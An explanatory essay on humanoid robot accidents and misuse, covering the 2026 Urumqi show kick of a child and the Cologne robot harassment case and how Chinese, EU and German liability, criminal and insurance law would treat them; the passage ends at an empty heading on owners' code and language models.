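A humanoid robot can also hurt someone without losing its balance. On June 1, 2026, a robot in a clown wig was performing martial arts at an amusement park in the botanical garden of Urumqi, the capital of China's Xinjiang region, when its spinning kick hit a kindergarten boy in the abdomen. He doubled over and crouched on the ground. A video of the kick spread worldwide within days.

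### What happened in Urumqi

The boy had leaned in close to the robot, according to Lim's Korean newspaper report, *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (2026). East Idaho News' *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* describes footage of children and adults standing around the robot while it throws a few punches and then turns to kick. China News Weekly's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) reports that the venue had no rigid barrier and that many children were watching at close range. No one has published a measured distance, but the boy was probably less than a meter from the robot's body, since the kick reached him.

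Chinese media identified the robot as a Unitree G1. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* calls it only a likely G1 and notes that no one has established the exact cause of the kick.

The boy's mother said he was not seriously hurt. Lim put the force of the kick at about 100 newtons and compared it to the impact of a 10-kilogram object, but 100 newtons is only that object's weight at rest. A kick can briefly exert much more force. For example, a 2-kilogram foot and shin that hit at 5 meters per second and stopped within 5 centimeters would exert an average force of 500 newtons.

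The parents complained to the police, and critics faulted the park for not apologizing, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026). NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* reported that the mother also criticized the staff's slow response. The parents said the robot was not autonomous and that staff were controlling it, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) by RT en Español, a Russian state outlet.

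Engineers are often said to have described the robot as working "as intended". This claim appears in the subheading of Prada's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (2026), but the body of the article names no engineer and contains no such statement. The subheading is therefore poor evidence of what anyone involved said, although it may well describe the machine accurately.

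### How a robot can kick a child and still work as intended

Programmers usually store a martial arts routine as a list of target postures, with an angle for every joint at every moment. Once someone starts the routine, the software steps through the list while the balance software uses the joint angles and the tilt of the body to adjust the motors and keep the robot upright. This doesn't require detecting people nearby, so unless the maker has added a separate check, the robot continues the routine even if a child is in the way. When its foot hits the child, the balance software corrects for the contact as it would for any other push.

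This also fits the parents' account. A staff member may have started the kick by pressing a button, then been unable to redirect the leg.

Staff may not have been able to stop the robot either. In March 2026, a humanoid performing at a shopping mall in Linyi, in Shandong province, hit a boy with its leg. Liu Xiaocheng, who works in the robot rental business there, told Legal Daily's *机器人租赁纠纷频发，责任如何认定* (2026) that the robot could not break off a movement in time once it had received the command. A humanoid stands on one foot during a spinning kick, so freezing it would probably make it fall. Zhu Haifeng of the testing company TÜV SÜD told Yicai in November that many humanoids have no emergency stop button for this reason. He added that someone running in to press one would be in more danger.

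The space therefore has to be clear before the kick starts. Suppose the leg reaches 0.7 meters from the robot's center, the robot drifts half a meter during the routine, and the kick takes one second. A rigid fence 1.2 meters away would be just enough. With only tape or no barrier, a child running at 2 meters per second could cover 2 meters during the kick, so someone would have to keep the crowd at least 3.2 meters back.

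A maker could also program the robot not to start a kick if anything is within that distance. The G1 already has a laser sensor and a depth camera in its head. Zhou Di, an engineer on a science ministry expert list, told Yicai in September that crowds easily block a robot's sensors and that avoiding obstacles while moving isn't dependable. He also said many shows don't reduce the robot's torque or range of movement, because that would spoil the effect. A check before the kick is simpler than avoiding people while moving, but it would miss a child who ran in afterward.

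### Other accidents at robot shows

At a festival in China in February 2025, a Unitree H1, which is about 1.8 meters tall and weighs about 47 kilograms, lurched at spectators behind a barrier. Security staff pulled it back, and no injuries were reported. The robot more likely stumbled than attacked, though many people who saw the video online described it as an attack. The quick steps a humanoid takes to catch itself look like a charge when seen from the front. A software fault is also possible, and the video isn't enough to determine the cause.

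The robot in Urumqi apparently kicked the child while carrying out its routine, whereas nobody had ordered the festival robot to lurch. An investigator would look for a fault in the festival robot or an obstacle on the ground. The main questions about the kick are why children were standing so close and why the robot could kick without checking whether anyone was in the way.

| Date and place | What the robot did | Barrier | Harm |
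|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, festival in China | lurched at the crowd | fence | none reported |
| November 2025, Xiangyang, science museum | spinning kick | none | girl, 5, lost four teeth |
| February 2026, Chengdu, mall | left its preset path | no physical barrier | older person knocked over and bruised |
| March 2026, Linyi, mall | martial arts routine | warning tape | boy hurt after crossing the tape |
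| March 2026, Shaanxi, mall | swung its arm in a dance | not reported | child hit in the face |
| June 2026, Urumqi, amusement park | spinning kick | none | boy hit in the abdomen, not seriously hurt |

The Shaanxi entry is the least certain. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), its source, is an AI-generated summary that also says the robot kept dancing after hitting the child. Lim described a similar accident with a G1 that month at a festival in Shanxi, a neighboring province with almost the same name in English, so both accounts are probably of the same accident.

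These cases do not give an accident rate, because they come from press reports and nobody counts the shows. There are certainly many shows. Legal Daily reported that the company database Qichacha listed 153,000 Chinese companies with business related to robot rental in April 2026. A former rental worker told Yicai in September that a quick learner could operate a common model after an hour or two, and that operators need no license.

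### Who pays under Chinese law

Zheng Fei, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told People's Daily's *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (2026) that a robot cannot be liable, so courts must apply the ordinary rules to the people involved. Under China's Civil Code, an employer is liable for harm its staff cause at work. Operators of public venues and organizers of mass events must take reasonable steps to keep visitors safe. If a third party causes the harm, that party pays, and a venue that neglected its duty pays a supplementary share. If a defective product caused the injury, the victim can claim against the maker or the seller.

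Luo Sikai, a lawyer in Fujian, applied these rules to the accident in Xiangyang, a city in Hubei province, for Yicai. The company Anda Chuangzhan ran the science museum's shows and employed the operator, so it would be directly liable. The museum would owe a supplementary share, which it could recover from the company. Unitree, which made the robot, would owe nothing unless someone proved a defect.

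In the Urumqi case, liability would fall first on the employer of whoever started the kick, and second on the park. If the park ran the show itself, it would fill both roles. On the published facts, the park would struggle to show that it took reasonable care, because a fence is cheap and a martial arts show attracts children.

The parents' responsibility is less clear. In March 2024, a child of almost four was running around when a restaurant's delivery robot in Chaozhou, Guangdong province, hit the child and cut their eyebrow. The family sued for a little over 10,000 yuan. The restaurant said its staff had repeatedly asked the mother to watch the child. According to People's Daily, the court held that the restaurant had not proved it took proper safety measures, but that the guardian had also been careless, and ordered the restaurant to pay half the losses.

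A court might assign the Urumqi parents a smaller share of the fault, because a park that stages a show for children invites them to come and watch, whereas a child running around a restaurant is in the way of its staff. If the parents saw no fence and other children standing next to the robot, they could reasonably assume that the organizer considered it safe to stand there.

The Xiangyang case shows that such a claim can move slowly even when the basic facts are clear. On November 12, 2025, a kindergarten class was watching the robot when it took two steps forward and kicked a girl. In Ziniu News's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), her mother, who had watched the security video several times, said the girl had been standing still. The museum said that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and that the robot was training and rehearsing, not giving a scheduled show.

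The family asked for the operator's qualifications and training records, the robot's logs and an investigation report, but received none of them. They estimated their past and future costs at more than 420,000 yuan and later asked for 150,000. In August 2026 the company offered 20,000 yuan on top of medical bills, as "humanitarian" aid rather than compensation. The company settled at the end of that month, after more than nine months and several days of national press coverage, and did not disclose the terms.

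In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on disputes involving AI. It confirms that makers and sellers are liable for defective AI products. It also lets a party who can't obtain evidence for objective reasons ask the court to collect it, and lets courts collect evidence on their own initiative where necessary. These evidence rules would have helped the Xiangyang family if they had sued. Zheng argues for also adjusting the burden of proof in highly technical cases where companies hold most of the evidence.

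Luo also pointed out that there is often no neutral body to divide responsibility among the parties after a robot accident, as the traffic police do in their report after a car accident. Without one, the victim has to go to court.

### Sorting accidents by human or algorithmic fault

One scholarly proposal for reforming Chinese law would first distinguish human fault from algorithmic fault. It treats existing law as adequate for careless operators and for faults in conventional software, such as a control that fails to respond. The difficult cases involve software that has learned its behavior from data, or that chooses in an emergency to hurt one person to spare another. In these cases, the proposal would place liability mainly on the manufacturer, which can find the cause and prevent a repetition at the lowest cost. Liability would not be strict, and manufacturers could use compliance with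 set technical standards as a full or partial defense.

The Urumqi kick is hard to classify. A person started the robot's fixed sequence with children in range, which suggests human fault. But someone else, at the maker or at a company that programs shows, had decided that the kick needed no check for bystanders. That person wasn't present and made no mistake on the day. Sorting incidents by fault works best when something malfunctions, and perhaps nothing did here.

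By the proposal's own test for algorithms, however, software that performed exactly as designed would still have failed. An algorithm would pass if a reasonable person in its place could not have avoided the accident either, but a human martial artist would normally have seen the boy leaning in and held back the kick.

An older accident is also hard to classify. At a trade fair in Shenzhen in 2016, a robot hit a glass booth, and the broken glass cut a visitor's ankle. The organizers said that a worker had pressed the forward button instead of reverse. The maker said that the robot's face cover had been open, which switched off its obstacle sensors. The worker made a mistake, but the maker had also built a robot that could drive with those sensors off.

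Victims need a rule for cases where the operator and the software may both be at fault, because otherwise the operator can blame the software and the maker can blame the operator. Nisevic and Ge (2026), in *When a Robot Kicks a Child*, a University of Leuven blog post, argue that the debate about liability should have started with why the robot was able to hurt a child at all, including whether it could perceive its surroundings and had proper safety limits. A court would have to consider much the same things under the European Union's new product liability rules.

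### What the EU's new directive would change

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date. A directive binds governments, so in a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't rely on it directly against a company. Judges there must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows.

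The date also matters for each robot. A G1 that an importer sold in 2025 stays under the 1985 rules, which contain neither a duty to disclose evidence nor the new presumptions. But if its owner installs a new kick routine in 2027, the routine may fall under the new directive, which counts software as a product. A studio that sells such routines would be a manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt.

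If the Urumqi show took place in an EU country in 2027 with a newly imported G1, the child could claim against Unitree. Because Unitree is outside the EU, she could also claim against the importer. She would not have to prove that either was careless.

She would have to prove that the robot was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges consider, among other things, the product's design and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to learn after sale, and the safety rules that apply to it. They ask what the public at large may expect, so it doesn't matter that the child had not read the instructions.

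Under the directive, if the child presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The family in Xiangyang had no such means of pressure. The directive's disclosure rule applies only to defendants in a product liability claim, so a show company that held the robot's logs would be subject to any disclosure rules its own country has.

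The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Like the directive it replaces, the machinery regulation that applies from January 2027 requires makers to prevent dangerous contact with moving parts or to fit guards or protective devices. A kicking leg has no guard, so a maker would need to show some other protection. Equipment made specially for fairgrounds and amusement parks is exempt, but the G1 the park used is a general-purpose robot.

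An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use creates the same presumption. The "as intended" description would help the maker here, because a kick that went according to plan is not a malfunction. But it would hurt the maker on the main question, because it implies that the design allows the robot to kick a person in front of it.

Finally, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect that the child has shown to be likely. This would probably matter more for the festival lurch, whose cause could be hidden in the balance software, than for a kick caught on video. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

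The directive doesn't cover the organizer unless it also made, imported or sold the robot. Whether the organizer is liable depends on national law. In France, whoever had custody of the robot would be liable even without being at fault, while a victim in Germany would generally have to prove carelessness.

### The safety distance and foreseeable misuse

Unitree could argue that the robot followed its buyer's commands and that the organizer let children stand within reach of its leg. It could also cite safety instructions such as its warning to R1 users to keep a safe distance. This argument is strong in China because the victim has to prove a defect, while the organizer's negligence is much easier to prove.

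Under the EU directive, if the robot was defective, the maker has to compensate the child in full even if the organizer was negligent. The maker can then try to recover part of the money from the organizer. The argument about distance therefore helps the maker only if the court concludes from it that the robot was not defective.

The child's best reply is that the organizer's mistake was foreseeable. The directive's preamble treats misuse as foreseeable when it is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and gives children's behavior as an example. Companies buy these robots to perform in malls and parks, where children gather at the front. In Linyi, staff had put up tape and repeatedly warned people to stay back, but a child still crossed the tape to touch a robot. Makers therefore cannot always rely on organizers to keep the crowd away.

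How well this reply works depends on when the robot was sold. A court judges a product as of the time it went on the market or, if the maker kept control of it afterward, the time that control ended. The Xiangyang kick happened more than six months before the one in Urumqi, but most of the press coverage came later, in August 2026. Unitree could therefore say that it had not known in June how organizers were using its robots. It could hardly make that claim about a robot sold in 2027. If it still sends software updates, it may also be liable for not adding a check to robots it sold earlier.

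A five-year-old can't tell a dance from the start of a spinning kick, and the operator can't stop the kick once it starts. The robot differs in both respects from a knife, since everyone knows what a knife does and its user controls it throughout. Unitree could still argue that a robot built to kick is dangerous to anyone within reach, as a knife is to anyone who touches the blade.

The outcome would probably depend on where the child was when the kick started. The girl in Xiangyang was standing still in front of the robot, so a simple check before the kick might have prevented it, provided that the sensors could see someone so small at close range. Such a check would not help if a child ran in half a second after the kick started, and the maker's case would then be much stronger. The maker's case would also be stronger if the show company had programmed the kick. According to Yangcheng Evening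 News' *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026), Anda Chuangzhan would not say whether it had done its own development on the Xiangyang robot, only that it provides operating services.

Blaming the parents would help the maker less in Europe than it helped the restaurant in Chaozhou. The directive allows a court to reduce compensation if the injured person, or someone for whom that person is responsible, was at fault. A child isn't responsible for her parents, so on a literal reading their carelessness would not reduce her claim against the maker. National law may also rule out blaming the child herself. In Germany, children under seven are not legally responsible for harm they cause, and courts apply the same age limit when deciding whether a child contributed to her own injury.

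Robot shows may not need kicks, though the maker might also argue that they do. The Xiangyang museum was still putting on shows with a Unitree robot in late August 2026, and its staff said the robot generally danced and could make some simple gestures.

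## The robot that Cologne police seized in October 2026

Police in Cologne, Germany, are investigating whether two teenagers deliberately used a humanoid robot to harass a girl in front of an online audience, whereas no one has suggested that the operator in Urumqi wanted the robot to kick a child. The reports from Cologne mention no physical injury, so the case depends more on what the teenagers intended than on how safe the robot was.

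### What happened outside the restaurant

Shortly before midnight on Saturday, October 10, 2026, a 16-year-old girl was standing with two friends outside a fast-food restaurant in Cologne's city center. According to WinFuture's *Vorfall in Köln* (2026), which closely follows the police statement, a robot about 1.2 meters tall approached her, touched her buttocks and made thrusting movements. Its suspected owner, also 16, and a 19-year-old companion filmed and livestreamed the scene while commenting on it. Officers found the robot in the trunk of a nearby car and seized it along with the suspects' phones.

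The robot wore sunglasses, a gold chain and a fake mustache. Koebler (2026), in *There’s Nothing Mysterious or Unusual About the Viral German Sexual Harassment Robot*, identified it as a Unitree R1. He reported that the owner had been streaming it for at least a few weeks, filming people's reactions as it danced, thrust its hips and walked into stores. Twitch temporarily suspended the owner's channel.

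According to Frauke Rostalski, a criminal law professor at the University of Cologne, in Walsroder Zeitung's *Sexuelle Belästigung durch Roboter* (2026), the girl says the robot touched her and made the thrusting movement deliberately. But one of the streamers posted a short clip and claimed that the robot had dodged a man and walked into a young woman by accident. Knauth (2026) adds in *Ermittlungen in Köln* that longer videos show the robot making sexual gestures after the collision.

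The public videos don't settle the matter. ABC News' *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes footage in which two young men escort the robot toward a group of women, where it bumps into one and hugs others. One of the men repeatedly shouts at the robot and pulls it back after it makes sexual gestures, and people nearby laugh. Reason's *Posting about this 'robot sexual assault' in Germany could be a crime* (2026) found no video that clearly showed groping and suggested that clumsy control might explain the contact. The police have better evidence because their own cameras cover that stretch of street.

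An accident could explain the collision but not the gestures that followed. A robot normally plays a stored movement only after someone starts it, and Unitree is unlikely to have shipped the R1 with these gestures. Knauth reports that Unitree advertises a way to teach the robot movements by demonstrating them. Somebody probably taught it the gestures in advance, which suggests a plan to embarrass strangers, though not necessarily to touch anyone.

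### Where the case stands

Police spokesman Christoph Bermel told the Associated Press on October 13 that both teenagers were suspects but had not been charged. He said investigators were examining whether someone had controlled the movements in real time or programmed them beforehand, and called the case "new territory for us". Five days later, Schebitz (2026) wrote in *Roboter belästigt 16-Jährige* that the investigation was still open and that essential facts remained unclear. No outlet appears to have reported charges or a dismissal since.

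The public may never see a reasoned judgment. German prosecutors and judges can end less serious cases against juveniles without a verdict, often after an educational measure such as an apology or community work. Trials of defendants who were under 18 at the time of the alleged offence are closed to the public. If a court tried the two defendants together, the hearing would normally be open because one of them is 19, but the judge could close it to protect the younger one.

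### Acting through a machine

Euronews' *Kölner Roboter-Fall* (2026) reports that criminal lawyers and ethicists agree that the machine is not to blame. German criminal law can easily hold a person responsible instead. The criminal code treats anyone who commits an offense, personally or through another person, as an offender. A robot isn't another person, so it counts as a tool. Someone who makes a robot hit a passer-by commits the assault himself, just as he would if he used a stick or set a dog on her.

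He doesn't have to control the tool at the moment of harm. A person who sets a trap has already acted when he sets it, and his intent at that moment is what counts in law. The same applies to a person who starts a stored movement next to a stranger.

There can be an offender whether someone steered the robot live or played back a stored movement, but the difference affects what a prosecutor has to prove about that person's state of mind. Sexual harassment and insult, the two offenses that Rostalski considers most relevant, both require intent under German law, so carelessness is not enough. A person acts with intent if they recognized the result as a real possibility and accepted it, even if they did not aim for it.

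| How the robot moved | What the person did | What a prosecutor would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Live steering | guided the robot toward her | that he wanted or accepted the contact and did not simply misjudge the distance |
| Stored movement | started it close to her | that he expected or accepted that it would touch or degrade her |
| The robot's own choice | let it walk among strangers | that he knew it might behave this way and accepted that |

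The last row would be the hardest to prove. Knauth notes that the maker advertises the robot as acting independently, and a defense lawyer could use that claim. The defense would be weak for an ordinary R1, because its owner has to steer it or start its movements. The owner's earlier streams would weaken it further, because after watching his robot thrust at strangers for weeks, he would know what it was likely to do.

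A robot can also touch someone without anyone intending it. WinFuture reports that a Saudi robot "tried" to grab a television presenter's behind in 2024, but a robot that was only gesturing while she stood beside it would look the same on video. The Cologne investigators therefore need evidence beyond the moment of contact. The phones may contain some, such as messages planning the evening or recordings of someone teaching the robot its gestures.

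Even an accidental collision might lead to criminal liability. Under German law, a person who creates a danger has a duty to prevent the resulting harm, and failing to do so can count as committing the offense. If the robot had bumped into the girl by mistake and then started thrusting, whoever could have pulled it away at once would have had to do so. One of the men in the videos did pull it back, which a court might see as an attempt to stop the robot or as part of the comedy.

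Who controlled the robot matters most for distinguishing the two suspects' liability. If they planned the stunt together, each is responsible for what the other did, regardless of who held the controller. If they had no common plan, the criminal court must establish who steered the robot, and if it can't, it must acquit both of steering it.

### Insult, harassment or assault

The police opened the case as an "insult on a sexual basis". Since 2016 Germany has also had a specific offense of sexual harassment, which covers harassing someone by touching them in a sexual way and carries up to two years in prison. Schebitz lists sexual assault as another possible offense, but that requires a sexual act of some gravity.

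The harassment offense fits the girl's account, but the law uses the words "physically touches" without specifying with what, so a defense lawyer could argue that the offender has to use his own body. That reading would be strange, because it would let someone do with a robot's hand what he may not do with his own. If a court accepted the argument, the prosecution could still rely on the offense of insult.

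Under the case law of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, a sexual remark is an insult only if it attacks the person's honor, according to *Die geplante Einführung der Strafbarkeit nichtkörperlicher sexueller Belästigungen*, an article published by the Humanistische Union, a civil liberties group. Making a robot thrust at a stranger while an audience laughs would probably qualify, because it treats her as a prop. Insulting someone in public raises the maximum sentence from one year to two. The article also discusses a 2024 proposal to extend the sexual harassment offense to conduct without physical contact, which could have covered the robot's gestures directly.

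Reason's writer doubted that the robot's behavior would count as sexual harassment in the United States, where the conduct generally has to be pervasive, severe or done with a specific intent. That comparison holds for the gestures but is weaker for the touching, because many American states treat a single unwanted touch as battery, and the German offense doesn't require a pattern either.

The adult sentencing ranges don't apply to the 16-year-old. Juvenile courts choose among educational measures, warnings and, in serious cases, youth detention. The judge decides whether to apply juvenile law to the 19-year-old, depending on his maturity and the kind of offense. The court can also confiscate an object used to commit an intentional crime. For a streamer whose channel depends on it, losing a robot that costs about 5,000 euros could be worse than a fine.

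### Compensation for the girl

German civil law requires anyone who unlawfully harms another person, on purpose or through carelessness, to pay compensation. It allows money for suffering when the injury is to a person's body, health, freedom or sexual self-determination, so the girl would not need a medical bill to have a claim. Awards for a single touch tend to be small.

The owner's age alone would not protect him from liability. A person aged 7 to 17 is liable if they were mature enough to understand that what they did was wrong, and courts assume they were unless they show otherwise. He may have little money now, but a German judgment stays enforceable for 30 years.

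Civil law is also more favorable than criminal law to a victim who can't tell which of two people harmed her. When several people take part in a wrongful act and no one can establish whose part caused the harm, each is liable for all of it. The girl could claim the full amount from the 19-year-old, who could then recover a share from his friend. She could also bring the claim in the 19-year-old's criminal trial, which German law does not allow when the defendant is a juvenile.

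Parents in Germany are liable for harm their minor child unlawfully causes, unless they show that they supervised the child properly or that the harm would have happened anyway. In 2012 the Federal Court of Justice held that the parents of a 13-year-old who had illegally shared music online had done enough by forbidding it, since they had no reason to suspect him. The duty to supervise shrinks as the child grows up, so parents of a 16-year-old generally have to do less.

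The Cologne parents' liability would depend on what they knew. If their son had spent weeks streaming a robot that harassed passers-by, and they had seen it, a general instruction to behave would probably not be enough. They presumably at least knew about the robot, because under German contract law a 16-year-old needs his parents' consent for a purchase of this size unless he paid with money they had given him to spend freely.

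### Strict liability for cars, dogs and robots

The earlier accident, in which a robot trips into a bicycle lane, is harder for a victim than the Cologne case because possibly no one was careless. Strict owner liability would solve that problem, and German law has two forms of it that look as though they might cover a humanoid.

The keeper of a motor vehicle is liable for injuries that its operation causes, even without fault, but the traffic act exempts vehicles that can't go faster than 20 kilometers per hour. Consumer humanoids are much slower, so the exemption would apply even if a walking robot counted as a motor vehicle. A lawyer could argue that it does, because the act defines motor vehicles as land vehicles that run on engine power and not on rails, without mentioning wheels. The exemption doesn't apply to vehicles operating under the special rules for driverless cars, but those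 rules concern vehicles with official approval for a defined operating area.

The other candidate is the rule for animals, which makes the keeper of a pet liable for the injuries it causes. The usual justification is that animals behave unpredictably. A robot whose software chooses its own movements is also unpredictable, though a remote-controlled R1 is much less so. German courts, however, treat strict liability as an exception that only the legislature can extend, so they would almost certainly refuse to apply the animal rule to a machine.

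Neither rule would have helped the girl in Cologne, because both cover injury to body or health and damage to property, but not a touch that leaves no injury. If a strict liability law for robots followed the same model, it would not cover her case either unless it explicitly protected sexual self-determination.

### Would household insurance pay?

Most German households have voluntary personal liability insurance, which covers damage that family members cause in private life. It normally includes children still at school, and coverage limits typically run to millions of euros. If a friend carelessly steered a robot into a cyclist, the friend's policy could compensate the cyclist.

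The policy wording could still exclude the accident. Standard terms exclude most motor vehicles, usually with exceptions for slow ones, but they weren't written with walking robots in mind. An insurer could also argue that someone who earns money by streaming his robot is running a business, which a private policy doesn't cover. An owner who wants certainty would have to ask the insurer for written confirmation before the first walk.

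Intent would be the obstacle to an insurance payment in Cologne, because German liability insurance by law does not cover harm that the insured person caused intentionally and unlawfully. If the girl's account is right, the owner and his friend would have to pay any damages themselves. The parents' policy might still cover their own carelessness in supervising their son, because his intent is not attributed to them. If the streamer's account is right and the collision was a careless accident, insurance could apply, but the girl would have a smaller claim.

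### Rules that Germany could adopt

The main argument for strict liability, which makes owners liable without fault, is that they choose to bring the robot out and get any benefit, while bystanders only bear the risk. The owner also has the logs, the controller and the purchase records, and knows who was steering. If a software fault caused the accident, the owner is better placed than a bystander to pass the claim on to the maker.

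The argument against strict liability is that the R1 moves slowly and weighs less than many dogs, and that courts can already handle careless owners. Strict liability would also make a hobbyist pay for faults in software that he can't inspect. A milder rule would presume that the person steering was careless unless he proves otherwise, as Germany already does for car drivers. That would deal with the missing evidence and still let a careful operator avoid liability, but it would not help the cyclist if the robot tripped through nobody's fault.

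Strict liability only helps an injured person if the owner can pay, so it usually comes with compulsory insurance. The cost of that insurance depends on accident rates that nobody knows. If one robot in 500 injured someone each year, with an average claim of 10,000 euros, claims would cost 20 euros per robot a year. At one in 50, they would cost 200 euros, which is still little compared with the price of the robot.

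North Rhine-Westphalia, the state that includes Cologne, already requires owners of dogs that weigh at least 20 kilograms or stand at least 40 centimeters tall at the shoulder to notify the authorities, microchip and insure the dog, and show that they know how to handle it. The owner of an R1, which weighs more than 20 kilograms, doesn't have to do any of this. The comparison isn't exact, since dogs bite on their own initiative, but it is hard to see why a new machine that can fall on a child should be subject to fewer conditions than a large dog.

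Humanoids could instead follow the rules for electric scooters. In Germany, riders must be at least 14, and each scooter must display a numbered insurance sticker. The sticker proves that the scooter is insured and lets a victim trace the insurer from a photograph.

A minimum age might make sense because a humanoid can hurt people and teenagers are more likely to treat it as a toy. European rules generally require drone pilots to be at least 16, but the same limit for humanoids would not have prevented the Cologne incident because the owner was 16. A limit of 18 would have barred him from taking the robot out alone, but his 19-year-old companion could have held the controller. Adults also make prank videos, so an age limit would be more useful against accidents. It would need a rule on who counts as the operator when an adult stands next to a child with a controller.

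The same drone rules require the operator of a drone weighing 250 grams or more to register and put the registration number on the aircraft. An R1 weighs more than a hundred times that much. A visible number on a hobbyist's robot would help victims when they are worst off, which is when the owner leaves before anyone asks for a name. China plans tamper-proof identifiers for its humanoids.

A registration number would have made little difference in Cologne, because the suspects were broadcasting themselves and the police found them quickly. A number also identifies the owner rather than the person steering, and clothing can cover it. The owner had dressed this robot in a tank top and sweatpants. But registration would cost little to administer while few Germans own a humanoid, and registering machines when shops sell them is easier than tracing them years later.

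Compulsory insurance with a visible sticker seems the most useful of these measures, because it would help an injured bystander find someone who can pay. None of them does much about deliberate harassment, but German criminal law already covers that if the police can prove intent.

### Harassment for an audience

Koebler argues that the Cologne case was not new. In his account, a streamer used an off-the-shelf gadget to bother people outside bars, as others have done for years, and it is not unusual for men to use technology to harass women on livestreams. He criticizes the police for treating the robot as mysterious and large news outlets for repeating their statement without looking up the streams. 404 Media, where he works, had already covered research on influencers who secretly film women with smart glasses.

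He is right about the motive, and the law supports him. A court can convict someone who steers a machine into a girl for fun without any theory of robot responsibility. His reading also usefully corrects headlines that blamed the robot and drew attention away from the two people with phones.

Unlike smart glasses, which can only record a woman, a robot can touch her while its owner stands several meters away. The owner can then say that the robot walked into her by accident, as the streamer did within days. Someone who gropes a stranger with his own hand can also claim that he stumbled, but when a robot is involved, the case can start with a dispute about whether the machine malfunctioned.

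The robot also leaves the target with fewer ways to respond. She can tell a man to stop, but with a robot she first has to work out who is controlling it. Pushing it away is risky, because it could fall on her or on someone else. A small robot in a mustache also looks funny, and when people laugh, it is harder for her to object without seeming humorless. In the Cologne videos some bystanders laughed, while Reason's writer noticed that others seemed annoyed or alarmed.

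Officers criticized inappropriate comments about the girl on the police's Facebook page and warned that sharing or joking about such incidents can make things worse for a victim. Reason objected that the police had also said some comments might be criminal without explaining which ones. The police would have done better to give examples, since vague warnings can discourage legitimate discussion, but their concern about the girl was reasonable given how widely the clips had spread.

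The recording is a separate legal question, and German law may offer little help with it. These suspects filmed openly, and Hoven, Friedrich and Schooltink (2026) argue in *Die aktuellen Vorschläge zum strafrechtlichen Schutz vor digitaler Gewalt* that current criminal law has no effective tools even against secret recordings.

Twitch's suspension addressed the motive most directly, since a stunt has little point without an audience. But it was temporary, and other people had already copied the clips to Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. By October 14, according to Koebler, the owner had posted an hour-long "statement" on Twitch in which he appeared with the robot in striped prison clothes. Police had seized the robot three days earlier, so he had either got it back, found another one or filmed the video beforehand.

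## When owners modify their robots

The owner of the Cologne robot had dressed it up and probably taught it its gestures. Other owners write their own software, replace parts or connect a language model, and a few people have put weapons on robots. Modifications like these can undo something the maker relied on when it judged the robot safe enough to sell. They can also make the person who modified the robot its legal manufacturer.

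Owners modify Unitree's G1 in many ways, because many buyers of the company's humanoids want to experiment with them. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026), citing the news site Tech Times, reports that 74 percent of Unitree's humanoid sales in 2025 went to universities, research institutions and individual developers.

### What the maker allows

Unitree asks G1 users not to make "dangerous modifications", but its product page doesn't explain which ones are dangerous. Only the developer version, the G1 EDU, supports programs that the owner writes. Unitree's *Terms & Policies* voids the warranty if the owner modifies the robot or opens its shell without permission. The warranty also excludes damage from the owner's programs, from other companies' batteries and from falls on level ground.

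The Slovenian distributor Legit is stricter. Its *Disclaimer and Safety Instructions* for Unitree humanoids prohibits all unauthorized modification. It also recommends staying at least one meter from the robot and tells users not to operate it near children or older people. Walking even an unmodified G1 down a busy sidewalk breaks these instructions.

| Change | Position of Unitree or its distributor | What the change can upset |
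|---|---|---|
| Costumes, signs, flags | Unitree's publicity features a dressed-up G1 | sensors, cooling, free movement of the joints |
| New movements | a built-in set on the standard G1, custom ones on the EDU | force and speed near people |
| The owner's own code | EDU only, at the owner's risk | balance and stopping |
| A language model in control | same as the owner's own code | predictable commands |
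| Other companies' batteries | forbidden | fire protection, steady power |
| Different arms or hands | Unitree sells hands for the EDU, and unauthorized changes void the warranty | mass and balance |
| Weapons | forbidden | the protection that distance gives bystanders |

### Costumes and new movements

In July 2025 a G1 named Jake the Rizzbot walked through West Hollywood in a cowboy hat and a tutu, with small flags on its arms, according to PinkNews' *‘Gay’ robot wearing cowboy hat and Pride gear spotted on the streets* (2025). Gadget Review's *A $13,500 Robot Is Begging on Chinese Streets* describes another G1 that knelt on a sidewalk with an LED display strapped to its back, asking for money to pay its electricity bill. The weight of such additions hardly matters, since a one-kilogram sign worn 15 centimeters behind the robot's center shifts its center of mass by about 4 millimeters.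 More likely problems are a hat brim in front of the head sensors, fabric caught in a knee, and clothing that traps heat around air-cooled parts.

As the kick in Urumqi suggests, a new movement can be dangerous even if the robot performs it perfectly. Dell's blog post *Teaching a Robot to Dance* describes free software by Mitch Chaiet that turns a phone video of a dancer into a routine for the G1. The software trains up to 200,000 simulated robots overnight on one desktop machine. Training of this kind typically rewards the simulated robot for copying the dancer without falling, and the simulation includes no spectators.

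In December 2025 a Unitree G1 humanoid robot kicked an engineer while imitating a person's movements. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) calls this a malfunction, but a robot working correctly would also have kicked the engineer if the person it was imitating had kicked.

### Owners' code and language models

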